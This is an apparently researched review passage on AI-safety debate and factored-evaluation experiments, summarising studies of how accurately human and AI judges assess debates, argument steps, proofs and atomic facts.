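Khan and colleagues also provide some evidence on whether judges make the same errors. When they pooled up to six verdicts on the same question, giving more weight to confident ones, accuracy in debates rose from 88 per cent to between 95 and 98 per cent. Pooling could not have helped this much if most judges had been wrong on the same questions. But it's unclear whether it cancelled out slips by individual judges or made up for weak arguments by the honest debater in some of the debates.

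### When judges can open the story

Two earlier experiments found no benefit from debate on questions from the same collection. For *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) hired 14 experienced writers to argue for either the right or the wrong answer to each question. Each argument had up to 500 characters and came with one to three short quotes. The 194 judges, all online workers, had 90 seconds to decide, during which they could look at the whole story and click on a quote to see it in the text.

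Some workers saw only the story, some saw the story and the quotes from both sides, and some saw the arguments as well. The results varied with how the experimenters had picked the wrong answer:

| How the experimenters picked the wrong answer | Story only | Story and quotes | Story, quotes and arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| It misled readers short of time | 70.2% | 74.0% | 71.2% |
| Careful readers rated it the best decoy | 62.5% | 72.3% | 67.7% |
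| Both | 68.0% | 73.3% | 71.7% |

Quotes raised judges' accuracy by four to ten points, even though half of the quotes came from writers defending a wrong answer. Those writers earned five times the usual bonus for each judge they persuaded. Adding the arguments did not raise accuracy further.

Workers were also more likely to choose an answer that came with more quotes. Each extra quote raised the chance by 2.8 points without arguments and by 4.2 points with them. Some workers may have counted the quotes instead of weighing them, or correct answers may have had more passages to cite.

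Neither writer in that experiment could reply to the other, so the same group added a round of counter-arguments in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022). The judges were the better-performing half of a group of 32 freelancers, and they had up to five minutes per judgment. Those who saw arguments, counter-arguments and quotes were right 72.2 per cent of the time and wrong 20.7 per cent, and otherwise abstained. Those who saw only the quotes were right 74.8 per cent of the time and wrong 17.5 per cent. The difference was not statistically significant, and it nearly vanished when the group changed the payments so that abstaining paid more on average unless a judge was at least 75 per cent sure.

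Poor writing probably does not explain the result. The researchers reread a sample of the arguments and counter-arguments alongside the stories and gave the sample an average rating above seven out of ten.

### Why the results differ

| Experiment | What judges could read of the story | Correct with opposing arguments | Correct in the comparison condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues, human debaters | Quotes only | 84% | 74% with a consultant |
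| Khan and colleagues | Quotes only | 88% | 78% with a consultant, 60% with nothing |
| Parrish and colleagues, one turn | All of it, for 90 seconds | 68–72% | 72–74% with the same quotes but no arguments |
| Parrish and colleagues, two turns | All of it, for five minutes | 72% | 75% with the same quotes but no arguments |

The experiments made different comparisons, so their results do not contradict one another. Parrish and colleagues tested whether arguments help a judge who already has the quotes from both sides, but did not test a lone consultant. Michael and colleagues, like Khan and colleagues, tested whether two opponents help a judge more than one advocate does. Neither team gave human judges the quotes from both sides without the arguments. Debate may have beaten consultancy mainly because the judge saw quotes from both sides.

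Khan and colleagues found some evidence for this explanation. With GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, accuracy was highest when debaters could only quote, lower when they could quote and argue, and lowest when they could only argue. Arguments gave the dishonest side more room to lie. Human judges did not take part in this test, but of the 16 who answered a survey, 81 per cent said they relied mostly on quotes.

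Michael and colleagues suggest instead that a claim becomes more credible when an informed opponent had the chance to refute it and did not, even if nobody quotes anything to support it. That would explain why judges did better in debates than in consultancies despite seeing fewer quotes, and it fits the judge's reasoning about Pashkov. Having people judge the same hidden-story debates with and without the arguments would help decide between the two explanations.

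Access to the story probably matters too. Workers with 90 seconds could search the text themselves, and they were right in 62 to 70 per cent of cases even without quotes, so the arguments had less to add. Nearly a quarter of the 91 who answered a survey about their strategies said they ignored the arguments because they did not trust them. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) similarly suggests that debate may help some judges more than others because it works best when it supplies information the judge lacks. Human judges in that study gained substantially from debate.

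Michael and colleagues also point to the judge's freedom to ask questions and their debates' open-ended length. The questions probably don't explain much, since human judges in the study by Khan and colleagues were equally accurate whether they could question the debaters or only read a finished transcript. The number of rounds may not matter much either. AI judges in that study did best after one or two rounds, and *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) found that AI judges were equally accurate on one-turn and two-turn debates.

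Open-ended debates might still help by making debaters more careful, because an opponent could reply to any claim. In the 2024 training study, researchers trained some models to win one-turn debates and others to persuade a judge as consultants. They then showed judges pairs of opposing arguments from each group in the same format, and the arguments from the debate-trained models led to more accurate verdicts. Learning to argue against an opponent had apparently made the arguments more useful, even though the opponent never got to reply. The writers in the one-turn human experiment, by contrast, had only judges to persuade.

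### How well people judge a single quote

None of these figures measures how often people correctly judge a single quote. Michael and colleagues left out questions that careful readers had marked as needing only one or two sentences of context, because a debater might have settled them with one quote. Khan and colleagues used a similar filter, and their judges ruled on whole transcripts. The newer human studies on COVID-19 claims and on how people correct their judgments also compare verdicts before and after a whole debate.

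People may do better on a single quote than on these questions, which required them to fit several passages together. But they could also do worse, because they wouldn't have later quotes or an opponent to help them notice a misreading, as judges in a debate do.

The attention checks in the one-turn experiment by Parrish and colleagues come closest to a direct measurement of how reliably judges settle small claims. About one task in ten was a check with an obvious answer. When workers saw quotes, the experimenters paired the wrong answer with a quote or argument from another question, so anyone who read it should have noticed it was irrelevant. When workers saw only the story, they could find the answer by skimming or with a text search. The median worker was right on 88.9 per cent of the checks, despite having scored at least 90 per cent on a reading test to qualify.

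That rate probably reflects haste more than poor comprehension. The workers had 90 seconds and earned most of their money from bonuses for correct answers, so they had reason both to try and to hurry. Giving workers more time or adding a second reader should prevent many such errors. But the irrelevant quotes were far easier to dismiss than any quote a skilled debater would choose. Pashkov's remark to the Cubans was genuine and relevant, but it supported the wrong answer.

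## Judging a single step of an argument

The experiments on hidden stories did not record how often people judged a single step of an argument correctly. Saunders, Rachbach and colleagues at the organisation Ought had tried to measure this earlier, in *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (2020). They tested factored evaluation on short arguments, with each judge seeing a single step and people filling every role.

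### How Ought built and judged its arguments

For each trial, an Ought employee read one of Roger Ebert's film reviews, chosen at random, and wrote a claim about it that was at least 90 per cent likely to be true or at least 90 per cent likely to be false. One example was "The film takes a progressive stance on gender relations." The same person then built a case for the claim, even if it was false. In the fullest version, the case had several subclaims, each supported by quotes from the review. A second person who had read the review picked quotes to undermine each step. These rebuttals could contain only quotes and were at most about 200 characters long.

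Ought called this structure a claim tree of depth 2. In a tree of depth 1, quotes supported the main claim directly, and at depth 0 the judges saw only the claim. Judges never saw the review. At depth 2, they answered one of two questions:

- Given these quotes for and against it, how likely is this subclaim to be true?
- Assuming that all of these subclaims are true, how likely is the main claim to be true?

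At least four people judged each step on a scale from 0 to 100 per cent, and Ought took a chosen percentile of their estimates. For example, if four judges said 10, 20, 30 and 40 per cent, the 25th percentile would be 17.5 per cent. A step passed if the chosen percentile was above a threshold, and the procedure accepted the main claim only if every step passed.

Ought built 51 trees and analysed the 49 that had at least four judgments for every step. The main claim was true in 24 of these and false in 25. The depth-2 versions had 207 steps, about four per tree. Judges made 2,722 judgments, 1,552 of them at depth 2.

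### How often the procedure reached the right verdict

Judges who saw a claim without evidence could only guess. Their median estimate was 50 per cent for both true and false claims, and when they had to choose, they judged 20 of the 51 correctly. Any success at greater depths therefore came from the arguments and quotes.

In the best depth-2 result, the procedure accepted 10 true claims and 1 false one, and rejected 14 true claims and 24 false ones. Its precision, the share of accepted claims that were true, was 0.91. Its recall, the share of true claims it accepted, was 0.42. It judged 69 per cent of the claims correctly, compared with 51 per cent for rejecting every claim.

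Ought chose the percentile and threshold for this result after seeing the data, so as to accept as many true claims as possible with a precision above 0.8. Other settings did worse:

| Condition for a step to pass | Precision | Recall | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st percentile above 23% | 0.91 | 0.42 | 0.69 |
| 1st percentile above 29% | 0.90 | 0.38 | 0.67 |
| 25th percentile above 50% | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.59 |
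| Median above 75% | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.55 |

With seven or eight judges per step, the 1st percentile is close to the lowest estimate, so the best setting nearly gave the most sceptical judge a veto. A depth-2 tree received about 32 judgments on average, and one estimate well below 23 per cent was usually enough to reject the claim. When the procedure used the median estimate instead, it did little better than rejecting every claim.

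A veto makes sense if false acceptance is the worse error, as Ought thought, but here it rejected more than half of the true claims. If steps failed independently, a recall of 0.42 over about four steps means that roughly one step in five failed in the arguments for true claims. At that rate, fewer than 2 per cent of 20-step arguments for true claims would be accepted.

### How much judges disagreed about the same step

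Judges given the same evidence disagreed about whether a claim was likely to be true. On average, they gave higher estimates to true claims than to false ones, but for most steps the mean estimate was above 50 per cent even when the claim was false. For some true claims, nearly all judges gave high estimates, but they never agreed as closely that a false claim was false.

More judges would average out the differences between individuals, but not this shared bias towards acceptance. The bias explains why Ought got more false acceptances when it used the average estimate than when it used a low percentile.

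Ought's researchers took the scatter as a sign that the task was not clear enough to participants. Some of it may also have come from claims with more than one reasonable reading, where judges could disagree without being mistaken.

### How false claims passed

Ought's researchers examined the errors made with the 25th percentile and a threshold of 50 per cent. They counted nine false claims that passed and 12 true ones that failed, although the accuracy of 0.59 in the table implies eight and 12. In eight of the nine false claims that passed, judges had overlooked that part of a claim had no evidence behind it. In eight, a step was so complicated that judges made mistakes. Seven of the nine had both problems.

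One false claim was that a film features "a group of high-school activists". The supporting quotes were "activists are rich kids angry at their parents" and "becomes a movie about slumming brats". The reviewer used "kids" and "brats" to mean immature people in their twenties. Several remarks in the review suggest this, including a mention that one member of the group has graduated from college, but they were hard to condense into a short quote.

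Ought's researchers express the problem in probabilities. Write *S* for the claim, *q* for the quote and *t* for the full review. Then

P(*S* | *q*) > 0.6, but P(*S* | *q*, *t*) < 0.1.

A judge who saw only *q* was right to call the claim likely, so better judges would not have prevented this false acceptance. Rebuttals were supposed to supply the missing context. In some trees a 300-character quote would have been long enough to do this, but in others the relevant remarks were spread over a review of perhaps 5,000 characters. A person allowed to explain the point in a sentence, with quotes to back it up, might have supplied that context.

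In another tree, the judges did make a mistake. The false claim was that the reviewer was glad that a film's political statement had been distributed globally although China had banned the film. Slightly shortened, the four subclaims were:

- The reviewer emphasises the film's political statements about Chinese history.
- The reviewer emphasises its criticism of Chinese Communism.
- The reviewer describes its politically charged reception.
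- The reviewer is excited that the film is spreading despite the ban.

All four subclaims can be true while the main claim is false. The reviewer was pleased that people would see the film's artistic treatment of history, not its politics. Three of the subclaims concern politics and one concerns the reviewer's excitement, but none connects the two. The judges had to say whether the main claim followed from the subclaims, and they assumed the connection.

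Missing evidence is hard to notice because a judge looking for a false sentence will not find one. The judge has to split the main claim into its parts (that the reviewer is glad, what the reviewer is glad about, and the ban) and look for support for each. The opponent could not help, because a rebuttal could contain only quotes and reviewers seldom write down what they are not pleased about.

### When the argument was at fault

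Judges rejected true claims mostly for other reasons. In eight of the 12 false rejections, the person who built the tree had made a mistake that contributed substantially to the rejection, such as wording a claim unclearly, choosing weak quotes or adding a subclaim more specific than the argument needed.

In six, the evidence was ambiguous or too indirect for a small tree. One review describes a character called Ruth, who has to deal with an old racist at the nursing home where she works, a pickup truck that belches smoke in front of her in traffic, and a stranger in a bar who gives away the plot of her new book. The paragraph as a whole is favorable to the film, but no single sentence is, so a judge who saw only one or two of them would have had little reason to believe that the reviewer liked it.

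Some of the errors may not have been errors. When Ought's researchers reviewed them, they found that the main claim was not clearly false in three of the nine false acceptances and not clearly true in five of the 12 false rejections, so the answer key was open to question in eight of the 21 cases.

A capable AI system would presumably build better trees than Ought's staff did, which should reduce false rejections. It might also be better at finding quotes like the one about slumming brats, which would increase false acceptances. Ought's experiment cannot show which effect would be larger. Its staff knew the purpose of the study, wrote both the claims and the cases for them, and had instructions to choose claims that suited small trees. The claims also required only short inferences from the text, so the results may not apply to arguments that need longer ones.

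### Experts who check individual sentences

Much of the newer evidence comes from researchers who needed labelled mistakes to test AI systems. They hired people with relevant training and often gave them a reference solution, so the results are closer to the best people can do than to what an ordinary judge would achieve.

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *FindTheFlaws*, had experts judge individual sentences. The AI models GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote 452 arguments for right and wrong answers to questions about surgery, American law and the grammar of Lojban, a constructed language. At least two reviewers read each argument and noted every sentence they considered illogical, untrue, misleading or otherwise seriously wrong. The reviewers were a surgical resident and a general practitioner for surgery, licensed attorneys for law, and two experienced members of the Lojban community. They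 could search the internet, and some consulted colleagues.

The reviewers agreed on about 80 per cent of the sentences in law and surgery and 84 per cent in Lojban. The figure for law slightly overstates agreement, because it counts a sentence as agreed on when only two of its three reviewers objected to it.

New experts then judged some of the same sentences, and Recchia and colleagues compared their verdicts with those on which the reviewers had agreed. The rates in this table follow from the accuracy figures in their paper:

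| Field | Who judged | Flawed sentences accepted | Correct sentences rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | One expert per sentence | 18% (36 of 196) | 4% (8 of 223) |
| Lojban | One expert | 13% (13 of 98) | 1% (1 of 83) |
| Surgery | Majority of three clinicians | 10% (4 of 39) | 9% (11 of 129) |

The experts in law and Lojban leaned towards accepting sentences, as Ought's judges had, and the law experts missed nearly one flawed sentence in five. The test excluded sentences that the reviewers disagreed on, 16 to 20 per cent of the total, and including them would probably have raised the experts' error rates. The experts also saw each sentence within the whole argument, which a judge in factored evaluation would not.

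An expert may also reject a flawed sentence for a different reason than the reviewers did. Recchia and colleagues had a language model compare the explanations. In law, the new expert's objection matched the reviewers' for about 115 of the 160 flawed sentences the expert caught. In Lojban, it matched for all 85. An honest debater who has found the real flaw in a legal argument might therefore face a judge who objects to something else.

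### Experts who check programs and proofs

People do much better when they can test a claim by running code. In another part of *FindTheFlaws*, pairs of programmers judged 648 short Python programs, about half of which contained a planted bug. They had to support each verdict with either an input that made the program fail or four test cases that it passed. The two programmers in each pair agreed on 97 per cent of the programs. A lecturer with a doctorate in computer science settled the cases where they disagreed or where both contradicted the original label.

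The same programmers also read written arguments about whether each program worked. Some arguments had the right verdict but faulty reasoning, and in most of these only one of the two programmers noticed a flaw. They could run the program to check the verdict, but that did not test the reasoning.

For Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues (2025), in *The Open Proof Corpus*, 13 people graded 5,062 AI-written mathematical proofs as correct or incorrect. All were former participants in the International Mathematical Olympiad or had reached the last stages of selection for it. They had official solutions where these existed, and could abstain if a proof was too convoluted or outside their expertise. Two judges graded about a tenth of the proofs and agreed on 90.4 per cent of these. If each judge errs with the same probability *p*, independently of the other, then

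0.904 = (1 − *p*)² + *p*²,

which gives an error rate of about 5 per cent.

That estimate is probably too favourable to the judges. If both overlook the same flaw, they agree, so the estimate leaves out errors they share. The formula also assumes that judges are as likely to fail a sound proof as to pass a flawed one, although Dekoninck and colleagues traced most disagreements to overlooked errors. In the whole collection, 57 per cent of the proofs are incorrect. If the same share of the double-graded proofs were incorrect, and every disagreement arose because one judge missed a flaw, a judge would have missed about 9 per cent of the flawed proofs.

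These figures are for whole proofs. A judge will reject a proof with several false steps after noticing just one of them, so judges may miss individual false steps more often than they accept flawed proofs.

### Agreeing on which step is wrong

People agree much less about where an error is than about whether there is one. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) tested this with AI-written solutions to hard physics questions, set out in numbered steps. Six annotators, trained with a video and worked examples, independently marked 18 solutions. Any two of them agreed 86 per cent of the time on whether a solution contained an error, but only 43 per cent of the time on which step was the first false one. If a difference of one step counts as agreement, the second figure rises to 64 per cent.

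In such cases, the annotators' rule was to mark the earliest mistake. For example, if step 2 of a solution uses a release height of 2*R* when the problem gives *R*, the first error is in step 2, even if a separate mistake in step 7 determines the final answer. With this rule, Yeadon and colleagues still found that two neighbouring steps were often both defensible as the first error. For their main study, physicists labelled 174 of the 237 solutions and AI models labelled all 237. The lead author then settled disagreements without seeing which side had proposed each label.

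Even a deliberately inserted error can be hard to locate. For *FindTheFlaws*, experts wrote or revised flawed solutions to 191 graduate-level science questions, aiming for a clear first error in each. A language model shown the correct and flawed solutions side by side marked the first error in the same place as the expert only 74 per cent of the time.

Disagreement about which step contains the error matters less in factored evaluation than in debate. If factored evaluation rejects an argument whenever any step fails, it makes no difference whether a judge objects to step 2 or step 3. In debate, an honest debater has to point to one step and convince the judge that it is false. If the judge thinks the error came a step later, the debater can lose the exchange even though both know the argument is bad.

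### Whether a gap counts as an error

Research teams also apply different rules to steps that leave something out, a fault that Ought's judges often overlooked. Yeadon and colleagues told annotators not to mark a plausible claim as false just because its justification was missing or incomplete. Dekoninck and colleagues wrote guidelines on how much a correct proof may omit.

Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Hard2Verify*, were stricter. Their annotators, most of them with graduate training in mathematics, labelled 1,860 steps in AI-written solutions to olympiad-level problems, with the official solutions for reference. A step failed if it relied on a result the solution had not properly justified, or if it built on an earlier mistake, even if it followed correctly from that mistake. Reviewers checked the annotations three times, and the whole effort took over 500 hours, or about 16 minutes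 per step. 42 per cent of the steps failed.

Judges in Ought's experiment were told to assume that the subclaims were true, so they should have accepted a valid deduction from a false subclaim, whereas Pandit and colleagues' annotators would have rejected the same step. Accuracy under one of these rules is therefore weak evidence of how well people would do under the other.

The labels in such collections also come from selected people and go through several checks, so they do not show how reliable one person's first judgment is. For *MathDebugger* (2025), 30 graduate students in science and engineering looked for the earliest error that invalidated a solution. Two reviewers checked every label, and the final data excluded annotators who were right less than 90 per cent of the time. *MathEDU* (2025) had three mathematics experts mark wrong steps in 4,048 answers by real students, and a majority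 vote settled disagreements. The experts' agreement on the type of error was 0.78 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

People who write out a derivation also leave gaps. *Verifying Human-Written Reasoning References* (2026) describes a method that automatically translates human-written derivations into formal logic and checks them. It examines 39 steps that the check flagged as not following from their premises. Human reasoning errors, such as omitting a required condition, caused 21 of the flags, so a formal check can catch gaps that the writer overlooked. But 11 flags came from translation errors and seven from errors in the dataset's annotations, so a person still had to determine which flags were genuine.

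### Whether smaller steps are easier to judge

Factored evaluation depends on small steps being easier to judge than whole arguments. Ought's comparison of depth-1 and depth-2 trees partly tests this. At their best settings, depth-1 trees had an accuracy of 0.65 and depth-2 trees 0.69. The difference is too small to show that the extra layer helped. Some depth-2 judges also had more to read, up to 400 characters of subclaims, while depth-1 judges had 200 characters of supporting quotes.

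Yeadon and colleagues ran a similar test with eight AI models as judges. The models did slightly worse when they saw a physics solution one step at a time, with the later steps hidden, than when they saw all of it. Their average accuracy, with flawed and sound solutions weighted equally, fell from 64 to 61 per cent, and the share of errors they located exactly fell from 26 to 20 per cent. The comparison is confounded, because a model that gives a verdict on every step has more chances to flag a sound step by mistake. People might also behave differently from the models.

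A judge who sees only a single step may not see the conclusion, which can help or mislead. When Yeadon and colleagues told seven of the models that a solution's wrong answer was correct, the models flagged far fewer errors. Without being given an answer, these models had located the exact error in 177 cases, but they now judged 98 of those solutions sound. The belief bias that worried Irving and colleagues would suggest that people react the same way. If they do, hiding the conclusion would protect them from being misled. It would also remove the warning that an implausible conclusion gives.

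The claim about the banned film suggests that much depends on where the argument is divided. Its four subclaims were simple, but the step that joined them was hard. If the tree had needed a fifth subclaim, that the reviewer was glad the film's political message in particular was reaching audiences, the joining step would have been easy. The judge of the new subclaim would have had to look for support in quotes about the film's artistry, and would have been more likely to notice that there was none. Splitting the second subclaim into two claims about Communism would have made the steps smaller, but the gap would have remained. A dishonest builder has no reason to add the fifth subclaim, so someone else has to notice that it is missing and ask for it.

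Dividing other arguments in this way does not help. In the case about the activists, the judge needed to see more of the review. In the case about Ruth, the evidence was the effect of a whole paragraph, and a judge cannot assess that effect from only a sentence or two.

Ought's researchers expected larger trees to deal with many of these problems, since they leave room for context and more gradual inferences. But larger trees also lead to more false rejections. The Lojban expert wrongly rejected only one correct sentence in 83, yet at that rate a judge would reject about a fifth of sound arguments with 20 steps.

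## Checking single facts against sources

When a debate ends in a fact about the world, such as how long the passport office takes, the judge has to compare the claim with a source. Researchers who measure how often language models state falsehoods pay people to do this for thousands of claims. They split a long answer into atomic facts, short statements that each contain one piece of information, and annotators label each fact as supported or not supported. An atomic fact is about as small as a leaf claim can be. But the annotators have no debaters to bring them evidence or challenge it, so they must find and judge it themselves.

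### One sentence of a biography

*FActScore* (Min, Krishna et al., 2023) applied this method to biographies of 183 people with Wikipedia pages, written by the AI systems InstructGPT, ChatGPT and PerplexityAI, which searches the web before it answers. The biographies contained 26 to 41 atomic facts on average, depending on the system. Min and colleagues chose biographies because they consist mostly of specific statements and contain few debatable opinions.

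One sentence claimed that Ylona Garcia had appeared in various television shows. It named three of them and spelled out the title of one, *ASAP*. InstructGPT split the sentence into atomic facts, which an annotator could then revise. (Over the whole collection, annotators divided the model's facts further in 18 per cent of cases and merged them in 34 per cent.) Another annotator looked for each fact in Wikipedia:

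| Atomic fact (paraphrased) | Label |
|---|---|
| Garcia has been on several television programmes | Supported |
| Garcia was on *ASAP* | Supported |
| The letters in *ASAP* are short for "All-Star Sunday Afternoon Party" | Supported |
| *ASAP* is a television programme | Supported |
| Garcia was on *Wansapanataym Presents: Annika PINTAsera* | Not supported |
| *Wansapanataym Presents: Annika PINTAsera* is a television programme | Irrelevant |
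| Garcia was on *Maalaala Mo Kaya* | Not supported |
| *Maalaala Mo Kaya* is a television programme | Irrelevant |

"Not supported" means that Wikipedia either contradicts the fact or contains no evidence for it, so Garcia may still have appeared in both programmes. The annotator marked two facts as irrelevant because they would matter only if she had.

The score of an answer *y* is the share of its atomic facts that the source supports:

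*f*(*y*) = (1/|*A*|) Σ 1[*a* is supported by *C*].

Here *A* is the list of facts in the answer, *C* is the source, and the sum counts the facts *a* in *A* that *C* supports. The Garcia sentence scores 4 out of 8, because irrelevant facts count towards the total. A single verdict on the whole sentence would have been "not supported", even though half of its facts were supported. In ChatGPT's biographies, 40 per cent of the sentences mixed supported and unsupported facts.

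The formula gives all facts the same weight and assumes that nobody could dispute whether the source supports each one. *OpenFActScore* (2025), which describes an open-source version of the method, lists the same assumptions. Equal weights are reasonable for estimating how often a model is wrong, but a debate may depend on a single fact that the debaters help choose.

Freelancers from the hiring site Upwork labelled the facts. They listed fact-checking among their skills, had passed a two-hour qualification test, and earned 15 to 25 dollars an hour. They could use only English Wikipedia as a source. Each biography cost about four dollars to label, or 10 to 15 cents per fact. At those wages, four dollars pays for 10 to 16 minutes of work, or well under a minute per fact.

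### Why agreement is not accuracy

Two freelancers independently labelled the same facts for a tenth of the biographies. They agreed on 96 per cent of the facts from InstructGPT, 90 per cent of those from ChatGPT and 88 per cent of those from PerplexityAI.

Two annotators can agree on a label and both be wrong. One biography stated that Zamfir Arbore had been on the staff of *Românul*. Wikipedia's page on *Românul* confirms this, but Arbore's own page does not mention it, and the annotator labelled the fact as not supported. A second annotator who read only Arbore's page would have given the same wrong label, and the two would have been counted as agreeing.

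Min and colleagues found this mistake when they re-examined 30 of PerplexityAI's facts that annotators had labelled as not supported. Three of the 30 labels were wrong. Because the sample is so small, the true error rate could be anywhere from about 2 to 27 per cent. The sample also included no facts labelled as supported, so it provides no evidence of how often annotators wrongly accept a fact.

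Rejecting a fact often takes more work than accepting it. One sentence in Wikipedia can be enough to support a fact, but an annotator who finds no support has to decide when to stop looking. In seven of the 30 cases, the error became clear only after reading a whole page. For example, a biography listed *Cleopatra* among Julia Faye's films, and the evidence against this was that her page didn't mention the film and the film's page didn't mention her. The annotator who missed the page on *Românul* stopped looking too early.

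Disagreement is also a poor measure of error. Min and colleagues traced only 21 per cent of the disagreements to annotators' mistakes. Most of the rest arose because the fact had more than one reasonable reading or one annotator was stricter than the other. At that rate, comparing two annotators' labels would have revealed mistakes on only about 2 or 3 per cent of the facts.

### How the permitted evidence changes the label

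An annotator who follows the rules can still reject a true fact if the source omits it. Min and colleagues searched the web for 30 facts from ChatGPT's biographies of little-known people, all of which annotators had labelled as not supported by Wikipedia. They found support for three. One was that Hibo Wardere had published a memoir called *Cut*, which Google Books listed but Wikipedia did not mention.

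A narrow source can also support a false claim, as the passport office's website does when the office is behind schedule.

In *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) let annotators use the whole internet. Three university students labelled 786 atomic facts from 18 AI-written biographies, after 40 minutes of training and a practice round of 50 facts. They could accept a fact that a reliable source strongly implied without stating it. All three gave the same label to 685 facts, or 87 per cent. Their Fleiss's kappa, a measure of agreement on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.77. When Zhao and colleagues reviewed 50 of the disagreements, they attributed 24 per cent to annotation errors, close to the share Min and colleagues found.

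They then took the students' majority label as the right answer and tested three automatic methods against it:

| Method | Evidence for each fact | Match with the students' majority |
|---|---|---|
| FActScore, automatic version | One Wikipedia page | 69.97% |
| SAFE | Five Google searches | 84.48% |
| BAFE, Zhao and colleagues' own method | One Wikipedia page, then one Google search if the page gives no support | 89.31% |

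The FActScore program differed from the students on 30 per cent of the facts. The students' majority answer served as the answer key, so this figure cannot show how often the students were wrong.

Zhao and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to the narrow evidence. For a biography of Lanny Flaherty, the program rejected the true statement that Taylor Hackford directed *The Devil's Advocate* because Flaherty's page does not mention this, although the film's page does. The program also had trouble with facts that made no sense alone, such as "The film was directed by Taylor Hackford" with no film named.

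More evidence did not always help. SAFE rejected the true claim that *City of God* had four Academy Award nominations because its searches kept returning a snippet that read "75 wins & 50 nominations". Those totals covered awards of every kind, which a person in a hurry could also overlook.

The students' kappa and their number of unanimous labels together imply that about three-quarters of their labels fell in one category, presumably "supported". If so, a program that accepted every fact without looking anything up would have matched the majority on 72 to 80 per cent of the facts, compared with FActScore's 69.97 per cent.

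Yet the automatic FActScore can estimate averages well. For each of the three systems, the best version of the program came within two percentage points of the share of supported facts that Min and colleagues' annotators found. An average can be accurate even when many individual labels are wrong, because false acceptances and false rejections cancel out. Errors can't cancel out this way in a debate that comes down to one fact, because it depends on a single label.

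An experiment in *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* (2026) isolates the effect of evidence by keeping the judge, an AI model, the same. The model judged 63 claims from AVeriTeC, a fact-checking collection, and 55 from a second collection, ClimateCheck:

| Evidence | Correct on AVeriTeC | Correct on ClimateCheck |
|---|---|---|
| Passages from one keyword search | 38.1% | 60.0% |
| A second search when the model asked for one | 47.6% | 56.4% |
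| The evidence supplied with the collection | 87.3% | 70.9% |

On AVeriTeC, the right evidence more than doubled the model's accuracy. People may search better than this system did, so the size of the effect may differ for them. But the result suggests that in a debate, the judge's accuracy on a single fact depends heavily on whether the honest debater produces the right source. Honest debaters often failed to do this in the hidden-story experiments.

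### Experts who check research reports

*DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) tested people on material much harder to check than biographies, using sentences from long reports that AI agents write after searching the scientific literature. The annotators were PhD students who had published as first authors in their fields, such as control theory, public health and education. Each proposed six research questions, received an AI-written report on each, and chose the three reports they felt most confident checking. The test set has 15 reports, which at three per person suggests only about five experts.

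The experts labelled about 40 sentences per report, 621 in all, against the published literature. Huang and colleagues picked sentences that mattered to the report's conclusions and ones that an AI checker had flagged as doubtful. They knew the answers to 143 of the 621 in advance. They had made 120 of these by changing real sentences from the reports to make them false, and the other 23 were narrow, cited claims that they had confirmed. The experts knew that their full pay depended on passing a hidden test, but not which sentences belonged to it.

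Working without AI help, the experts judged 87 of the 143 hidden sentences correctly (60.8 per cent), although they reported high confidence. Calling every sentence "unsupported" would have scored 84 per cent, or 80 per cent at the intended ratio of four unsupported claims to one supported. The experts had no reason to do this, since they did not know the ratio, and about three-fifths of all the sentences they saw were supported.

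Most of the hidden sentences were false, so the score mainly reflects how well the experts caught falsehoods. They made 56 errors. Even if they wrongly rejected all 23 true sentences, they accepted at least 33 of the 120 false ones. They therefore accepted between 28 and 47 per cent of the false sentences, a higher rate than the 18 per cent for the legal experts in *FindTheFlaws*.

Each item was a whole sentence, which counted as unsupported if any part of it was unsupported. One original sentence credited Guo and colleagues with a finding about how antibiotic resistance genes (ARGs) spread in soil, and Forsberg and colleagues with another about how long such genes persist. The altered version swapped the two names. An expert could recognise both findings as true and still miss the swap. Another alteration changed "about one ARG per 1,000 bacterial cells" to one per 300.

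The 60.8 per cent therefore measures the ability to find an error as well as to judge it. A debater who had noticed the swap could have asked the judge only whether Guo and colleagues reported the first finding, which the judge could have checked by opening one paper. The experts would probably have done better on that narrower question.

A later check supports this. About a month after the main work, Huang and colleagues revealed the hidden sentences to the experts and explained how they had made them. The experts agreed with the intended answer on all but one (99.3 per cent). They had already seen many AI explanations and had been told the intended answers, so this was not an independent test. But it suggests that the experts could recognise nearly all the errors once someone had pointed them out.

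The checking was also slow. Experts spent over 400 hours on the whole collection of 944 sentences, 323 of which came from computer science reports and were labelled by the researchers' own team. That is about 25 minutes per sentence across all rounds of labelling, compared with less than a minute for a fact in a biography.

### What changed when experts reviewed AI evidence

After the unaided round, the experts went through three rounds of auditing, for the total of four that the paper counts. In each auditing round, an AI agent gave verdicts with reasons and evidence, and the experts decided whether to revise their labels. Huang and colleagues told the experts that both the agents' verdicts and their own earlier labels contained errors, but not how good each agent was.

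| Round | AI agent under review | Sentences needing expert work | Correct on hidden sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 621 | 60.8% |
| 1 | SmolAgents, running on GPT-4.1 | 361 | 80.4% |
| 2 | DeepFact-Eval, running on GPT-4.1 | 247 | 85.3% |
| 3 | DeepFact-Eval, running on GPT-5 | 182 | 90.9% |

Before the second audit, the experts did no better than the 84 per cent they would have scored by rejecting every sentence. They did better from then on, and by the end they had 13 errors left, so they were accepting at most 11 per cent of the false sentences.

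Huang and colleagues also report how verdicts changed when experts saw an agent's answer. The shares they give match the first audit, and correspond to these numbers of hidden sentences:

| Before the audit | Sentences | Expert right afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Expert and agent both right | 64 | 64 |
| Expert right, agent wrong | 23 | 19 |
| Expert wrong, agent right | 40 | 32 |
| Expert and agent both wrong | 16 | 0 |

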